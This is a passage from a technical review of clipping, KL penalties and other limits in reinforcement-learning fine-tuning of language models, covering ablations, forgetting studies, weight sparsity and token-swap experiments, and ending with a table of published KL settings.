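| EPIC | 38.06 | 25.28 | 77.92 | 16.11 | 39.34 |
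| DAPO | 31.67 | 24.03 | 76.25 | 9.86 | 35.45 |
| CTPO | 30.14 | 20.97 | 76.04 | 8.75 | 33.98 |
| GSPO | 30.00 | 20.56 | 73.44 | 7.36 | 32.84 |
| GRPO | 23.61 | 16.81 | 69.48 | 4.72 | 28.65 |

EPIC beat GSPO by 6.5 points on average and did best on every test. But CTPO, which also uses prefixes, beat GSPO by only about one point, so using prefixes cannot by itself explain EPIC's lead. The size of the limits may matter more. For a 1,000-token prefix with a mean token probability of 0.8, EPIC allows ratios from about 0.25 to 5.1, while GSPO allows only 0.74 to 1.49 for a 1,000-token response. The baselines used their published default settings, so a GSPO run with a wider interval might have closed part of the gap. The researchers also chose each run's best checkpoint by its scores on the same tests, which inflates all the results.

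An ablation supports using the geometric mean $\bar{p}_t$. It instead divided the budget by the prefix's full probability, which shrinks exponentially with length, and almost all the clipping happened at the start of responses. This version ended training with 27.1% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 33.3% for standard EPIC.

A separate experiment compared EPIC with the two forms of routing replay, each added to GRPO with DAPO's wider upper bound.

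| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, wider bound | 30.83 | 25.00 | 73.44 | 6.67 | 33.98 |
| With the trainer's routing replayed | 32.50 | 28.75 | 75.94 | 10.00 | 36.80 |
| With the sampler's routing replayed (R3) | 32.50 | 24.17 | 79.06 | 10.00 | 36.43 |
| EPIC, no replay | 36.67 | 25.00 | 76.56 | 14.17 | 38.10 |

EPIC's lead of 1.3 points is about as large as the difference between its own averages in the two tables, and each form of replay beat it on one test. These results suggest that EPIC did about as well as replay on this model.

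EPIC also used 77.5% less memory than replaying the trainer's routing and 93.0% less than R3. These figures cover ordinary memory in the process that coordinates training, not GPU memory. Part of R3's memory use is avoidable, because its software stored each expert's number in four bytes, while the other form of replay used one.

### What EPIC's guarantee proves

EPIC's theory rests on an exact formula for the improvement:

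$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = S(\pi), \qquad S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t r_{1:t}\, A_\mu(s_t, y_t)\Big]$$

From this, Li, Wu and colleagues derive a condition modeled on TRPO's. For any λ ≥ 0,

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\geq\; S(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathcal{D}(\mu, \pi)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the largest KL divergence per token over all prefix lengths. An update that makes the right-hand side at least zero therefore cannot reduce the expected reward.

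This inequality holds only because a KL divergence cannot be negative. $S$ already equals the left-hand side, so the inequality reduces to $0 \geq -\lambda\mathcal{D}$. Any other nonnegative quantity that is zero for an unchanged policy could replace $\mathcal{D}$, and the inequality is tightest at λ = 0, where there is no limit. TRPO needs its penalty because its surrogate is inaccurate away from the old policy, but EPIC's surrogate has no such error, and Li, Wu and colleagues say that λ only regularizes the update. The result does not show that a limit on prefixes is necessary or how tight it should be.

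Sampling noise is a better argument for the limit. Suppose each token's ratio is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. After 1,000 tokens, the prefix ratio still averages 1, but its variance is about 21,000. A typical ratio is below 0.01, so a few responses with enormous ratios determine the estimate of $S$, and no practical batch is large enough to average out the noise.

The guarantee also does not cover the algorithm as implemented, so the evidence for EPIC comes from its experiments. EPIC takes the root of the prefix ratio, replaces exact advantages with GRPO's estimates, and computes each token's gradient only through that token's own probability. Its rule also does not enforce the KL budget, because dividing by $\bar{p}_t$ loosens the limit and clipping removes a gradient without moving the policy back.

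### Turns as a unit for agents

A model that uses tools writes in turns, such as a search query or a final answer, and receives new information only between them. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats each complete turn as one action and clips the product of the token ratios in that turn. The paper proves that an objective built from token ratios has an extra error because it doesn't account for how earlier tokens in a turn change the context of later ones.

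The reduction in the penalty from using turn ratios can be small. With ten turns of 500 tokens, advantages of at most 1 and a distance of at most $D$ per token, the bound for token ratios has a penalty of about 50 million × $D^2$. Turn ratios remove the error within turns, which is about 5 million × $D^2$, but the other 45 million × $D^2$ remains if the changes within each turn add up in the worst way.

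Their method beat strong baselines on search, tool-use and automation tasks with models of 4 and 30 billion parameters. It also changes how it shares the advantage among turns and tokens, so the gains cannot be attributed to the turn-level ratio alone.

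## 2026: experiments that take the limits away

Most of the comparisons so far replace one limit with another, so they cannot show which part of a limit keeps training stable. Other experiments remove the parts one at a time. GRPO's gradient for a single token has two that can be separated:

$$M_t \cdot r_t \cdot A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The mask $M_t$ is 0 if clipping has removed the token's contribution to the gradient and 1 otherwise. The importance ratio $r_t$ is a weight that corrects for data sampled from an older policy. Setting either one to 1 removes only that one's effect.

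### Training without a mask

Qi and colleagues reused the test from the FP16 experiments, in which a sound algorithm should bring a 1.5B model to nearly 100% on 1,460 mathematics problems. They trained in BF16, which makes numerical issues easier to see, and made four updates for each batch of 512 responses.

| Method | Mask measures change from | Cap on the weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with importance weights | no mask | none | collapsed |
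| CISPO | no mask | 3 | collapsed sooner |
| MiniRL, a variant of PPO | the trainer's recomputed probabilities | none | collapsed |
| MiniRL with a cap | the trainer's recomputed probabilities | 3 | collapsed sooner |
| DPPO | the sampler's probabilities | none | stable, nearly 100% |

Training therefore still needed a limit, even at a very low learning rate. MiniRL's collapse also suggests that the limit must be measured from the sampler's probabilities. Because MiniRL and DPPO differ in other ways, Qi and colleagues changed only the probabilities from which DPPO measures its limit, and it collapsed too. However, measuring from the sampler's probabilities is not always enough, since GRPO did so in the VeXact experiments and still lost more than half of its reward.

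The finding that capping the weight does harm is compatible with earlier results, in which truncated importance sampling delayed or prevented collapse. Those experiments compared a capped correction for the sampler–trainer mismatch with no correction, while this one compared it with an uncapped correction. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap does harm because it mostly weakens the signal from rare tokens, whose ratios vary most.

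### The few updates that do the damage

To find out which updates cause the collapse, Qi and colleagues started from the unmasked policy gradient and looked for the smallest mask that would stabilize it. The mask they found blocks a token only if

$$A_t < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mu(y_t) - \pi_\theta(y_t) \geq 0.5$$

where μ is the sampler's probability. It can apply only to tokens that had a probability of at least 0.5 and appeared in a worse-than-average response. At most 0.5% of updates met the condition, yet blocking them was enough to keep training stable. Raising the threshold to 0.8 led to collapse.

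This is a very loose limit. If a token's probability starts at 0.9, PPO with ε = 0.2 stops pushing it down at 0.72, while this mask allows updates to keep pushing it down until 0.4.

The same mask failed when it measured the fall in probability from the trainer's recomputed values, which suggests that updates alone did not cause all the damaging gaps. At the first update on each batch, the current and recomputed probabilities are identical, so any gap from the sampler's probabilities must come from the mismatch between sampler and trainer. The successful mask may therefore work partly by discarding tokens on which the two disagree.

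Qi and colleagues propose that heavily penalizing a token to which the model assigns a high probability can corrupt what it has already learned. In their experiment, removing updates that do this prevented collapse in one small model, but this does not show that adding them to a stable run would cause collapse.

### Clipping without correction, and correction without clipping

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown for 300 steps with two updates per batch, removing GRPO's importance weight and its mask separately. Setting the weight to 1 hardly affected stability and made learning only slightly worse. DAPO and GSPO also remained stable without the weight. Removing the mask from GRPO made training very unstable.

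*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* reports similar results for a 1.5B model on school mathematics, with much older data. In one setting, the responses were 8 to 23 updates old. Versions with and without importance weights performed almost identically, but REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient with neither weights nor clipping, collapsed.

Clipping may be why the weights matter so little, because most of the weights left after clipping are probably close to 1. DPPO allows a rare token's ratio to reach 100, so these results do not show that DPPO's weights are unnecessary.

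The paper also derives the uncorrected gradient without assuming that the current policy wrote the responses. Suppose each update aims for the best policy under a KL penalty toward the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, with coefficient τ. By the formula for π\*, that policy gives every response $i$ to a prompt the same value of

$$a_i = r_i - \tau \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

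where $r_i$ is the reward. Software can therefore approach this policy by minimizing the squared differences between these values. At the start, every log ratio is zero, and the first gradient step is proportional to

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward. This is GRPO's gradient without the mask, the weight or the division by the standard deviation.

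The derivation does not guarantee that training finds the best policy, and the paper gives a counterexample. Three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the data keep coming from an old policy that chooses them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.58, so each update changes the actions' logits in proportion to −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. The second action gains most because it is common in the data, and the policy converges to it instead of the best action. Exact importance weights would eventually favor the best action, whereas clipping only limits how far the policy moves before it gets new data. Importance-weight correction should therefore matter again once the data are old enough.

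The same experiments suggest that the usual clipping interval is narrower than necessary. Widening it to between 0.4 and 3 sped up learning without destabilizing training, except when all the data came from the initial model. Raising the learning rate while keeping the usual interval did not produce the same improvement.

It also mattered which updates the mask blocked. A version that dropped every token outside the interval improved quickly at first but tended to collapse later. Unlike PPO's mask, this version also blocked updates that would move a token's probability back toward the interval.

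### When removing clipping did no harm

Zhang and colleagues found one exception. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, finished 300 steps on Countdown with a reward of 0.74. Its reward was 0.71 without correction and 0.73 without clipping.

They attribute this to smaller updates. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. But the optimizer in these runs, a version of Adam, divides each parameter's update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which largely cancels any factor that applies to the whole batch. The main remaining difference is that ordinary GRPO gives extra weight to prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

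Qi and colleagues also left out the division by the standard deviation, yet their unmasked runs collapsed. They made four updates per batch, so their data could be three updates old, compared with one update in the Dr. GRPO test. Their responses could also be thousands of tokens long, and the sampler–trainer mismatch tends to grow with length. Run length may also explain the difference, since some collapses on Countdown appeared only after 300 steps. The Dr. GRPO result shows that clipping is not always needed in short runs with fresh data, but it provides little evidence about longer runs.

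Zhang and colleagues also tested an objective modeled on GPG, a method that uses neither importance ratios nor clipping. Training collapsed after about 120 to 180 steps in both runs, but a strong enough KL penalty stabilized it.

### One update per batch

In the Countdown run where GRPO collapsed despite fresh data, training made one update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and clipping never took effect. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained the same way on math problems, also got much worse late in training.

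A KL penalty toward the starting model with β = 0.001 did not prevent the collapse on Countdown, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. Zhang and colleagues tested no other coefficient in this setting, and 0.001 is 40 times smaller than the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, so the result is not strong evidence against KL penalties in general.

Zhang and colleagues blame the Countdown collapse on the lack of a trust region. But the VeXact run also had no working limit, and it kept improving because its sampler and trainer matched. The mismatch between sampler and trainer in the Countdown run could therefore have caused the collapse. Repeating the Countdown experiment with identical arithmetic in both would test this.

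### LGPO: a gate based on likelihood

Zhang and colleagues propose a limit that still works when every ratio is 1. Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO) ignores a response if the current policy already considers it very likely. It keeps a response only if

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \leq -0.15$$

The threshold corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.86 per token. LGPO would discard a response whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9 and keep one whose tokens all have a probability of 0.8. It applies the plain policy gradient, without importance weights, to the responses it keeps.

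The motivation is a theorem about small changes to a distribution. If one outcome has probability $p$ and changes by δ, the smallest possible KL divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

The proof approximates the KL divergence by half the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared change in probability divided by the old probability. For a given change to one outcome's probability $p$, this sum is smallest when the probabilities of all the other outcomes grow or shrink by the same factor. For a change of 0.001, the smallest KL divergence is about 25 times as large at $p$ = 0.99 as at $p$ = 0.5.

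The theorem does not fully justify the gate, because it compares changes of equal size, while gradient steps produce changes of different sizes. With two possible tokens and directly adjustable logits, a step on the sampled token changes its probability $p$ by about $2\eta A p(1-p)^2$. The resulting KL divergence is about $2\eta^2A^2p(1-p)^3$, which is about 63,000 times smaller at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$.

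Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these gradients are small but argue that Adam makes updates largely insensitive to gradient size. But Adam rescales the combined gradient, so a near-certain token still contributes little if the batch also contains many uncertain ones. The argument is more plausible once most tokens in the batch are near-certain.

Ablations on Countdown provide better evidence:

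- Discarding the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps.
- Discarding only likely responses with positive advantages also led to collapse, so likely responses with negative advantages were harmful too.
- Applying the gate only some of the time led to collapse, and the less often it acted, the sooner this happened.
- Also discarding unlikely responses made little difference, with a reward of 0.71 instead of 0.72.
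- A looser threshold led to early collapse. A stricter one held back the reward and eventually destabilized training as well.

LGPO discarded 24.7% of tokens on Countdown, compared with 1.6% for GSPO's clipping. About half of the discarded tokens had zero advantage and would not have contributed to learning. Another 45% had negative advantages and only 6% had positive ones, so LGPO lost little information from successful responses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that penalizing a likely but failed response can damage correct steps within it. Their explanation resembles Qi and colleagues', and in both studies stability depended on blocking some penalties on likely text.

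On four mathematics benchmarks, LGPO averaged 26.0% accuracy with the 3B model, compared with 25.5% for GRPO, and 34.0% with the 1.5B model, compared with 33.0%. It also shortened one pass through the data by 15%, from 3.37 to 2.85 hours, because the trainer no longer had to recompute old probabilities. Methods that reuse the sampler's probabilities, such as DPPO, already avoid most of this recomputation.

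LGPO also worked with older data. With 16 updates per batch on Countdown, it finished with a reward of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for GRPO and 0.70 for a combination of the two. Zhang and colleagues still expect LGPO to fail once the data are old enough, because it does not correct for their age.

The experiments cover only models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and tasks that a program can check. LGPO is also a trust-region method only in a loose sense, since it never measures how far the policy has moved.

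### Are changes to rare tokens cheap or costly?

Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that changing a rare token's probability has a large downside, while Qi and colleagues argue that PPO restricts such changes too much. The table compares the two measures for the rare and common tokens in Qi and colleagues' example, with a third token added. The KL divergences are calculated assuming that the probabilities of all other tokens grow or shrink by the same factor.

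| Change in probability | Total variation distance | KL(old‖new) in nats | Theorem's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 to 0.5099 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 1.82 |

The first two changes move the same amount of probability, so their total variation distances are equal. The KL divergence is about 48 times larger for the rare token. The theorem suggests it should be larger, but its approximation for the rare token is about 50 times too high because the theorem holds only for changes much smaller than the starting probability.

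In Qi and colleagues' example, the change to the common token is about 19 times larger than the change to the rare one by both measures. The papers therefore disagree less than their general statements suggest. LGPO's experiments do not test the harm from rare tokens either, because LGPO uses the average over a response, which a single rare token barely affects.

### Why CISPO succeeded at a much larger scale

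CISPO caps a token's weight but never removes its gradient, and training with it collapsed in two of Qi and colleagues' settings. Yet Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) chose it for ScaleRL, the training recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They ran ScaleRL on an 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps.

To compare methods, they fitted the success rate on held-out problems to the curve

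$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is compute, $R_0$ the starting success rate, $A$ the ceiling and $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which training has achieved half of the total gain. A larger $B$ makes the curve steeper. In the first comparison, CISPO and GSPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. But when the researchers put DAPO's loss into the finished recipe, it reached a similar ceiling and was only less efficient, with $B$ = 1.77 instead of 2.01. Much of DAPO's original disadvantage thus depended on the rest of the recipe.

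CISPO was also easier to tune. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave similar results, while DAPO's performance ceiling changed with its upper clipping bound. GSPO needed a clipping interval about ten times wider than its developers used. It also diverged several times, and on Scout, a large mixture-of-experts model, restarting from an earlier checkpoint did not help.

The table compares ScaleRL's main settings with the two in which CISPO collapsed.

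| | ScaleRL | 1.5B stability test | 30B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome for CISPO | stable | collapsed | collapsed |
| Training problems | about 52,000 | 1,460 | about 13,000 |
| Responses per update | 768 or more | 128 | 512 |
| Greatest age of data, in updates | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Cap on the ratio | 4 to 8 | 3 | 5 |

Older data cannot explain the collapses, since ScaleRL's data could be the oldest. A mixture-of-experts design alone cannot explain them either, because CISPO was stable on Scout too. Numerical precision is a more likely factor. Khatri and colleagues computed the logits with 32-bit numbers, which reduces the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. But removing the 32-bit logits from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8B model, so precision cannot be the whole explanation.

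ScaleRL's larger batches and wider range of problems may also have helped, because a few damaging updates have less influence when averaged with many others. ScaleRL also used half the learning rate of the 30B run.

Truncated responses are another possible cause. Khatri and colleagues found that training with batches of 768 typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of responses reached the length limit. ScaleRL interrupts long reasoning and prompts the model to answer, which kept truncation below 5% for most of the 8B model's training. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time to find which of them lets CISPO work without a mask.

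## 2025 and 2026: how far trained models move and what they forget

The experiments described so far test whether training stays stable and scores rise under a given limit. Other studies compare a model before and after training and measure how much its response probabilities, weights, or choices of individual tokens changed. Many of the training runs they examined had few effective limits, yet the changes were still very local by some of these measures.

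### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a 7B robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

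A gentler training run forgets less but also learns less, so comparing one reinforcement learning run with one SFT run would show little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost intact while SFT damaged them, with the largest difference in mathematics.

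To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers built a much smaller task that they could repeat many times. They trained a small network to recognize clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it got at recognizing clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure of change explained when fitted with a quadratic curve.

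| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL(starting model‖trained model) | 96% |
| KL(trained model‖starting model) | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 52% to 55% |
| Change in the weights | 34% to 58% |

The first two measures use only inputs from the new task, so developers can monitor them without knowing which old abilities are at risk. The second is the divergence that a KL penalty is meant to limit. For the language models, the first measure explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates.

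They also tested the relationship by choosing the training labels themselves. In the digit task, they could calculate which perfectly accurate labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended more on what the network learned to output than on the training algorithm.

### Why a model's own responses help

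Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the gap. The model learns from its own responses, and training penalizes the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the chemistry task and found that forgetting depended on the source of the responses, not on the penalties. Models trained with GRPO, or with a simpler method that used only their own correct responses, forgot little. Models trained with SFT forgot more, as did those trained with SimPO, which penalizes wrong answers but takes its examples from outside sources.

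Their theory starts with the policy obtained by removing the original model's wrong responses and keeping the relative probabilities of the correct ones. This policy has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any policy that is always correct. Suppose a model writes one correct solution with probability 0.2, another with probability 0.05, and is otherwise wrong. Removing the wrong responses gives a policy with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a KL divergence of 1.39 nats from the original. SFT on examples that all use the second solution would train the model toward a policy 3.00 nats away.

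Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient methods reach the closest correct policy if the set of possible policies is convex, which is generally not true for neural networks. Ordinary gradient steps also favor responses that are already likely. If the logits could be adjusted directly, exact gradients would eventually put all the probability on the first solution, at a distance of 1.61 nats, which is above the minimum but well below 3.00.

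Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion about on-policy data with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training each model on one task, they measured how much performance it lost on average on other tasks, including safety tests. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement. The examples for SFT came from a 70B Llama model.

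| Trained task | Llama 8B, SFT | Llama 8B, GRPO | Qwen 7B, SFT | Qwen 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | gain 25.2, loss 27.8 | gain 18.4, loss 3.4 | gain 24.2, loss 5.6 | gain 17.0, loss 0.2 |
| General knowledge | gain 11.1, loss 38.5 | gain 14.6, loss −0.2 | gain 9.4, loss 14.6 | gain 8.4, loss 0.2 |
| Countdown | gain 25.5, loss 36.4 | gain 60.4, loss −0.5 | gain 10.4, loss 29.2 | gain 29.2, loss −0.3 |

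The researchers list one learning rate per model without distinguishing between methods, so a lower learning rate for GRPO probably does not explain the difference. Lowering the learning rate for SFT reduced forgetting, but the model then did not reach the same score on the trained task, even with more passes through the data.

The responses also need to be recent. SFT caused severe forgetting even on correct responses that the starting model had written before training. Generating new responses at the start of each pass mostly prevented it. A likely reason is that once all the fresh responses are correct, their updates cancel on average, because the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero. With a fixed set, training keeps raising the probability of those exact texts.

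### Exceptions to the pattern

Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did. Across their two smallest models, the correlation was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation. When they trained Llama 1B on general knowledge, SFT on another model's answers produced a larger divergence than SFT on its own earlier answers (48.4 against 39.3) but less forgetting (28.9 points against 34.6). GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in the same model with no forgetting. A model can therefore diverge a lot without losing abilities, though a small divergence is still an encouraging sign.

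Reinforcement learning can also cause substantial forgetting. In the 2026 study of distillation by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, copies of Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO on mathematics lost an average of 11.43 points on harder competitions. This figure probably overstates the typical loss, because the researchers counted a test as "harder" only if at least one GRPO-trained model reached no more than 97% of the starting model's score. Still, the loss is too large to fit the claim that reinforcement learning causes barely any forgetting. The starting model scored about 66% on AIME 2025, so it had more advanced mathematical ability to lose than the models in the earlier studies.

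One remedy the researchers tried resembles a KL penalty on prompts from outside the training domain. An ordinary KL penalty measures change only on the training prompts, so it may miss damage elsewhere. While distilling a student on school mathematics, the researchers mixed in programming prompts and used the starting model as the teacher for those prompts. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, while accuracy on school mathematics fell by only 0.18 points. Scores improved on five of the eight tests outside the training domain.

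### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of public models before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning and related preference methods left 68.5% to 96.0% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15%. The changed weights lay in nearly all layers. Training only those weights produced a model nearly identical to the fully trained one, but the researchers could identify which weights to train only after a full run.

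However, these models store their weights in BF16, which rounds away small changes. Near 0.02, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 can disappear. With a learning rate of one millionth, Adam typically moves a weight by about a millionth per step, so it would take about 60 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. The fixed tolerance is a separate problem for very small weights, because a weight of 0.0001 can change by 10% and still count as unchanged.

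In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a test that detects any change in the stored number. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The lowest values for reinforcement learning came from NVIDIA's prolonged training, which lasted more than 3,000 steps. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers and got the same performance with no sparsity. Most of the apparently unchanged weights had therefore changed, but by too little for BF16 to record.

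Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, because reinforcement learning also favors particular weights. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. Rounding could produce some of this overlap, because the runs shared their starting weights and BF16 records small changes more easily in small weights. When the researchers rotated some layers' weights without altering the model's output, the overlap fell to the level expected by chance. But a rotation also changes which weights are small, so rounding could contribute to that drop too.

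Their measurements of each weight matrix as a whole are better evidence of a real difference. SFT noticeably rotated the matrices' dominant directions, which account for most of their effect, while reinforcement learning hardly moved them.

On-policy distillation changes fewer weights than SFT but more than reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, found that 8.1% of Qwen3-8B's weights stayed the same after SFT, 51.6% after distillation and 77.2% after reinforcement learning. Distillation also moved the weights a greater total distance than reinforcement learning did. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that distillation moved the weights only 55% as far as reinforcement learning. The choice of teacher may explain the disagreement. Shen and colleagues used a larger model as the teacher, whereas Wang, Zhou and colleagues used copies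 of the student that had already undergone reinforcement learning, so their students may have had less to change.

### How many token choices change

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers ran both models in each pair on the starting model's solutions to MATH500 problems and checked whether they preferred the same next token. The preferred token differed at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice was usually the starting model's second or third choice, and the starting model's entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times higher than elsewhere.

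The paper states that the trained model never preferred a token outside the starting model's top five, but its table shows that this happened at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. At the higher rate, a 1,000-token response would contain about one such token, so training occasionally promoted tokens that the starting model ranked low.

Counting only the positions where training changes the most likely token misses some important changes. If a token's probability rises from 51% to 99%, it remains the most likely token, but the model will write it almost twice as often. In *Sparse but Critical*, the most likely token stayed the same at around 30% of the positions where training substantially changed the distribution.

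### How much explicit limits contribute

KL penalties had little effect on these measurements. Chen, Razin and colleagues compared GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one, and found similar gains and losses except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They updated the policy immediately after generating each batch, so clipping had no effect. In a test by Mukherjee and colleagues, 69.8% of weights stayed the same with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one.

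Clipping affects which tokens change. *Sparse but Critical* compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the same data with upper clipping bounds of 1.2 and 1.28. The tighter bound left more positions nearly unchanged, but the distributions that changed most moved further than under the looser bound. It also concentrated the large changes where the starting model was uncertain, while the looser bound allowed more changes to confident predictions.

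However, on-policy data does not guarantee that a model stays close to its starting point, as the collapse on Countdown with fresh responses showed. The comparisons of forgetting mostly cover successful runs, so they show that models often keep their old abilities without explicit limits, but not that training without those limits is safe.

### Changing only those tokens

To test whether the few changed tokens account for the improvement, several researchers had two models write a response together. In *Sparse but Critical*, one model wrote most of the response, and the other supplied the next token wherever their distributions differed substantially. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024. The number of swaps excludes cases where both models chose the same token.

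| Training method | Main writer | Swaps per response | Share of tokens | Main writer's accuracy alone | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | starting model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| GRPO | trained model | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | starting model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | trained model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Swapping a small share of tokens was enough to produce or erase the whole improvement. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of allowed swaps increased, so the gain did not depend on a single token.

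Akgül and colleagues report that replacing the starting model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. Their method almost guarantees this result, because both models always chose their most likely token, so the replacements reconstructed the trained model's response. Two other tests are more informative. Inserting random plausible tokens did not help. Using the trained model's choice only where the starting model was uncertain recovered all of the improvement for one pair of models and part of it for the others, so some disagreements mattered more than others.

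*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by sampling from the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wherever it and the trained model preferred the same token. Where the two models disagreed, which was about 4% of the time, the paper used the trained model's preferred token. The table gives results on 120 AIME problems.

| Method | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
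|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 19.32% | 61.4% |
| Starting model with swapped tokens | 18.44% | 67.5% |
| Starting model with "Alright" as its first word | 13.23% | – |
| Starting model | 10.00% | – |

The swaps recovered 90.5% of the improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 77.0% to 108.6%. They also solved more problems over many attempts than the trained model did. This suggests some of the trained model's other changes reduced the variety of its solutions without adding much accuracy.

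The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the starting model to begin with that word alone recovered 35% of the improvement. To test whether the other swaps helped only by making the model less random, Zhang, Lu and colleagues kept "Alright" but used the starting model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed. Accuracy reached only 14.74%, so the trained model's specific tokens mattered.

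Replacing a small share of tokens can still substantially change a response. With the swaps, the starting model wrote about 96% of the tokens, but the average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, almost as long as the trained model's 6,504.

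## How the limits are set in practice

Theory is little help in choosing the size of a limit, because the limits that work in practice are far looser than those that guarantee improvement. Developers usually start from a published setting and adjust it if training goes wrong. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which trained a model to write formal proofs, took its KL coefficient of 0.02 from an earlier recipe. That recipe's learning rate made training unstable, so the researchers kept the coefficient but lowered the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁶.

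Recipes also combine limits differently. *DeepSearch* (2025), which adds tree search to training on mathematics, uses DAPO's clipping bounds and no KL penalty. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) uses a lower upper clipping bound and a small KL penalty, with the same values for mathematics, web search and logic puzzles. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on a mixture of their own responses and a stronger model's solutions. It clips the updates from the models' own responses and uses no KL penalty.

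| Source | Date | Setting | What the number controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | β = 0.01 to 0.02 | cost per nat of leaving the starting model, subtracted from the reward |
| *DeepSeekMath* | February 2024 | β = 0.04 | cost per nat at each token, in the loss |
| *Rewarding the Unlikely* | June 2025 | β = 0.02 | cost per nat at each token, in the loss |
| *Scaling Up RL* | July 2025 | β = 0.0001 | cost per nat at each token, with a reference that engineers reset |
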